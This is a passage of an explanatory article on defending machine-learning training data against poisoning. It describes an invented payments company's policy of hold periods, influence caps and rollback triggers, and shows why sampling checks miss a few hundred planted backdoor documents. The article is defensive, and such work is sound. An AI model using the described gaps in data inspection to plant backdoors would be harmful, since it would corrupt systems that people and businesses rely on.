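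Under China's standard, developers assess a sample from each source for illegal or harmful content before collecting from it, and reject the source if it contains too much. English translations of the 2024 version give the limit as 5 per cent. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025.

A limit of this kind can remove a thoroughly bad source, but it was not designed to find planted examples. Suppose a source has a million documents, of which 250 contain a backdoor. That is 0.025 per cent, or one two-hundredth of the 5 per cent limit. If an inspector reads 4,000 documents chosen at random, the chance that none of the 250 is among them is

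(1 − 0.00025)^4,000 = 37 per cent

Even if the sample includes a bad document, the source still passes, because one in 4,000 is far below the limit. The inspector may also fail to recognise it, since a page that plants a backdoor needn't contain anything illegal.

NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy that supplied many of the terms for these attacks, is more useful for listing what could go wrong than for setting limits. The UK's code comes closer to a usable rule. According to *New DSIT survey on AI and software cyber security*, the technology ministry and the National Cyber Security Centre launched the code in 2025 and supported a European standard, EN 304 223, on the same subject. The code calls for developers to record where and when they got public data, because they may discover that it was poisoned only after training, if at all. With these records, a company that hears about a compromised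 website can check whether it used pages from the affected dates.

DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports that 80 per cent of the 123 responses to the ministry's consultation supported the plan for a code followed by an international standard. But Sackley argues in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, an opinion piece from the University of Southampton, that Britain still has no standard for what counts as a trusted training dataset and no single public body responsible for the problem.

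*A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, reports a survey in which 45 per cent of European organisations cited the AI Act as a framework, 26 per cent cited NIST and 26 per cent followed no framework. Organisations that follow one still have to choose their own hold periods and limits.

### A policy for a payments company

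The following policy is for an invented company with about 1.4 million training examples. The company retrains its fraud detector every week on confirmed fraud cases, live transactions and purchased data. A separate model, trained on scraped web text, checks merchants' websites for fake shops. All the limits are illustrative, and a real company would set them from its own measurements.

| Source tier | Check | Minimum and maximum age | Cap on influence | Approver |
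|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed fraud cases | Two investigators agree, using evidence other than the detector's score | 1 day; 3 years | 30% of training weight; no merchant supplies over 2% of cases | Head of fraud operations |
| Live transactions | Software looks for linked accounts and compares the data with a fixed earlier month | 14 days; 1 year | 60% of training weight; no merchant supplies over 1% of transactions | Manager of the detector |
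| Bought data | Staff verify the signature, hash and provenance record; experts read a sample | 30 days; 2 years | 10% of training weight; no supplier over 5% | Head of security and purchasing manager |
| Scraped web text | The company stores its own copy, removes duplicates and applies blocklists | 90 days; 1 year | May send a payment to human review, but not approve or block it | Head of security |

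The weights produce the caps in the first three rows. The company gives each of its 30,000 confirmed frauds a weight of 10, because they are rare and reliable. It gives each of its 1.2 million live transactions and 200,000 bought records a weight of 0.5. The weighted totals are 300,000, 600,000 and 100,000, or 30, 60 and 10 per cent.

Confirmed fraud cases have the shortest hold because the investigation has already taken time. The main risk is that a dishonest merchant files a false report, so investigators also need evidence from the cardholder or the bank.

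Live transactions are the hardest to protect. Fourteen days gives some customers time to report payments they didn't make, but payment firms commonly wait 120 days before judging a model. The cap on each merchant stops one business from flooding the data, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who adds transfers slowly. In the Milan simulation, planted transfers made up about 1.1 to 2.4 of every 10,000. At that rate, 1.2 million transactions would include 132 to 288 planted transfers, or about four to ten for each of the attacker's thirty accounts. Any cap low enough to exclude these would exclude ordinary customers too.

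The company therefore adds a rule for stolen accounts. When a customer reports a theft, investigators go back to the earliest sign of the intruder and recheck every payment since. Payments still in their 14-day hold never reach training with the wrong label. If older payments have already been used in training, the company corrects their labels before the next weekly run.

Bought data carries a risk that the company shares with its competitors. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75 per cent of firms were already using AI. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) reports that, in the same survey, the three most common data suppliers accounted for 33 per cent of all those that firms named. One compromised supplier could affect several banks at once, so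 a fraud that gets past one bank's detector might get past its rivals' too. The 5 per cent limit gives the company a reason to keep at least two suppliers.

For scraped text, the cap lets the model's score trigger human review but not approve or block payments. If the score could approve payments, a thief could plant text to make fake shops look honest, and if it could block them, somebody could plant text to make an honest competitor look fraudulent. The cap makes both attacks less rewarding, though an attacker could still waste the reviewers' time. The company loses little freshness from the 90-day hold because the model reads each merchant's current website when it makes a judgement.

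OWASP suggests storing outside data, data under preparation, data ready for training and data from live operation in separate areas, with access only for people who need it. An engineer who can edit incoming files would then be unable to edit the approved training set. For AI agents, OWASP also recommends that different people write, review and deploy changes to material such as rating datasets. The payments company applies the same rule to its detector, so nobody can approve data that they prepared.

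A rollback begins if any of these things happens:

- a supplier or investigator reports that somebody could have altered data already used in training
- a stored hash doesn't match the file
- the detector scores more than one point below a fixed version from six months earlier
- confirmed losses from one type of fraud double in the week after an update

The engineer on duty can order a rollback alone, at any hour, but the heads of fraud and security must agree before the company returns to the newer version. The company made rolling back easier because it loses only a few days of freshness if a rollback proves unnecessary, while a delayed rollback could let a theft continue.

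### A request for same-day data

One Tuesday morning, analysts notice a new fraud. Thieves open shops, take a series of small payments from stolen cards, then charge a large amount. The company has found 2,000 suspicious payments since midnight, and cardholders have confirmed 60 of them. Losses are running at €80,000 a day. The product team asks to train on all of Tuesday's transactions and release a new detector that night, although the policy requires a 14-day hold.

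The company handles the request in four steps:

1. The fraud team writes a temporary rule that sends large payments to newly opened shops to human review. This needs no training and takes effect within an hour.
2. Two investigators check the 60 confirmed payments. These become confirmed fraud cases and can enter training on Wednesday, after the one-day hold.
3. The product team requests an exception for the remaining transactions. It has to state which records it wants, what it expects to gain, which version the company would roll back to and when the exception ends.
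4. The heads of fraud and security decide together. The product manager who made the request has no vote.

They have four realistic choices. The estimates below are invented and cover the 14 days until Tuesday's data would normally be available. If they did nothing, the fraud would cost €1.12 million.

| Choice | Share of the fraud stopped | Remaining losses | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary rule only | 60% | €448,000 | Included in the normal review budget |
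| Rule, plus training on the 60 confirmed cases | 75% | €280,000 | As above |
| Rule, plus a same-day detector that can only add alarms | 80% | €224,000 | €28,000 for extra false alarms |
| Rule, plus a same-day detector that replaces the old one | 80% | €224,000 | Possible loss of €1 million if the data contains tampering |

Most of the benefit comes from the rule and the confirmed cases, both of which the policy allows. That is worth checking before anyone argues about an exception, because someone who asks for "today's data" may really want a quick response.

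To let the same-day detector add alarms without removing any, the company runs it beside the old one and uses whichever score is higher:

final score = max(old score, new score)

If a thief has planted payments to make a certain kind of fraud look honest, the new detector may give that kind of fraud a low score. The old detector's score also counts, so the company still stops any payment that detector would have stopped. But the thief could cause false alarms, so the company limits the extra alarms to the number its reviewers can handle.

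This option costs €252,000 in total, which is €28,000 less than training only on the confirmed cases. Replacing the old detector costs €224,000 plus p × €1 million, where p is the chance that tampering in Tuesday's data causes the full loss. It is cheaper only if

p < 28,000 / 1,000,000 = 2.8 per cent

Nobody at the company can show that p is below 2.8 per cent in data that includes an active group of thieves. The two heads approve 14 days' use of the detector that can only add alarms. After that, the company trains its regular detector on the Tuesday transactions that have passed their checks, and deletes the temporary detector. The training starts from a version that never used the exception data.

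Some urgent requests don't need training. If a supplier offers a fresh list of stolen card numbers, the company can check payments against it from the first day and keep it out of the training set until its 30 days are over. An error on the list might then block a card for an afternoon, but the supplier could correct it without anyone repairing a model.

### Who pays when product and security disagree

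In most companies, delay hurts the product team, while the security team takes the blame for an attack. If each team considers only its own losses, the product team will want no hold period and the security team will want a very long one. The hold-period formula adds the two losses, which helps only if someone is responsible for both.

The teams may also see the data differently. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes security staff as seeing data mainly as something to protect and machine-learning staff as seeing it mainly as a resource. In its survey of 12 people, those with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. This is weak evidence, but it agrees with an earlier study of 72 people, cited in the paper,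 which found that machine-learning practitioners had little awareness of such threats because their employers put working features before security.

One solution is to give a single executive a budget that covers fraud losses, lost sales and the cost of attacks. Another is to charge the cost of each decision to the team that made it. The product team would pay for the repair if it got an exception and the data turned out to contain tampering, while security would pay for the extra fraud during the hold if it refused one. In the example, refusing to train on anything but the confirmed cases would cost security €56,000 in extra fraud, so it would be less tempted to refuse everything.

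Such charges are flawed, though, because weekly sales and fraud figures show the effects of delay, but no figures show the attacks that a hold prevented. After two years without an incident, the hold will look like a waste of money, and the product team will have data to support that view.

The company can test its own checks to see whether it holds new data for the right length of time. Suppose a separate team adds 50 harmless fake records to a copy of the held data every quarter. If staff find 20 of them in the first two days and only two more in the next 12, the product team has a good case for a shorter hold, and the security team has a good case for better tools. If staff find most of them in the second week, the longer hold is catching records that a shorter one would miss. The company can also count how often managers waive each rule. If they waive a rule every week, it is probably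 too strict, or else the approvers have stopped examining the requests.

False alarms also harm people who have no say in the dispute. A customer whose honest payment is held for review loses time and perhaps a hotel booking, and the merchant loses the sale. Unless the company puts a monetary value on these losses, both teams will treat false alarms as nearly harmless. The detector that could only add alarms looked cheap partly because its €28,000 cost included only the reviewers' wages.

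Suppliers can bear some of the cost too, but usually only if the contract requires it. A buyer can require a supplier to report a breach within, say, two days, keep delivery records for three years and pay to replace affected data. Large banks can probably insist on such terms. A small payments company buying the same files may have to accept the supplier's standard contract. If it does, the tampering risk stays with the company, and its policy should allow that supplier less influence.
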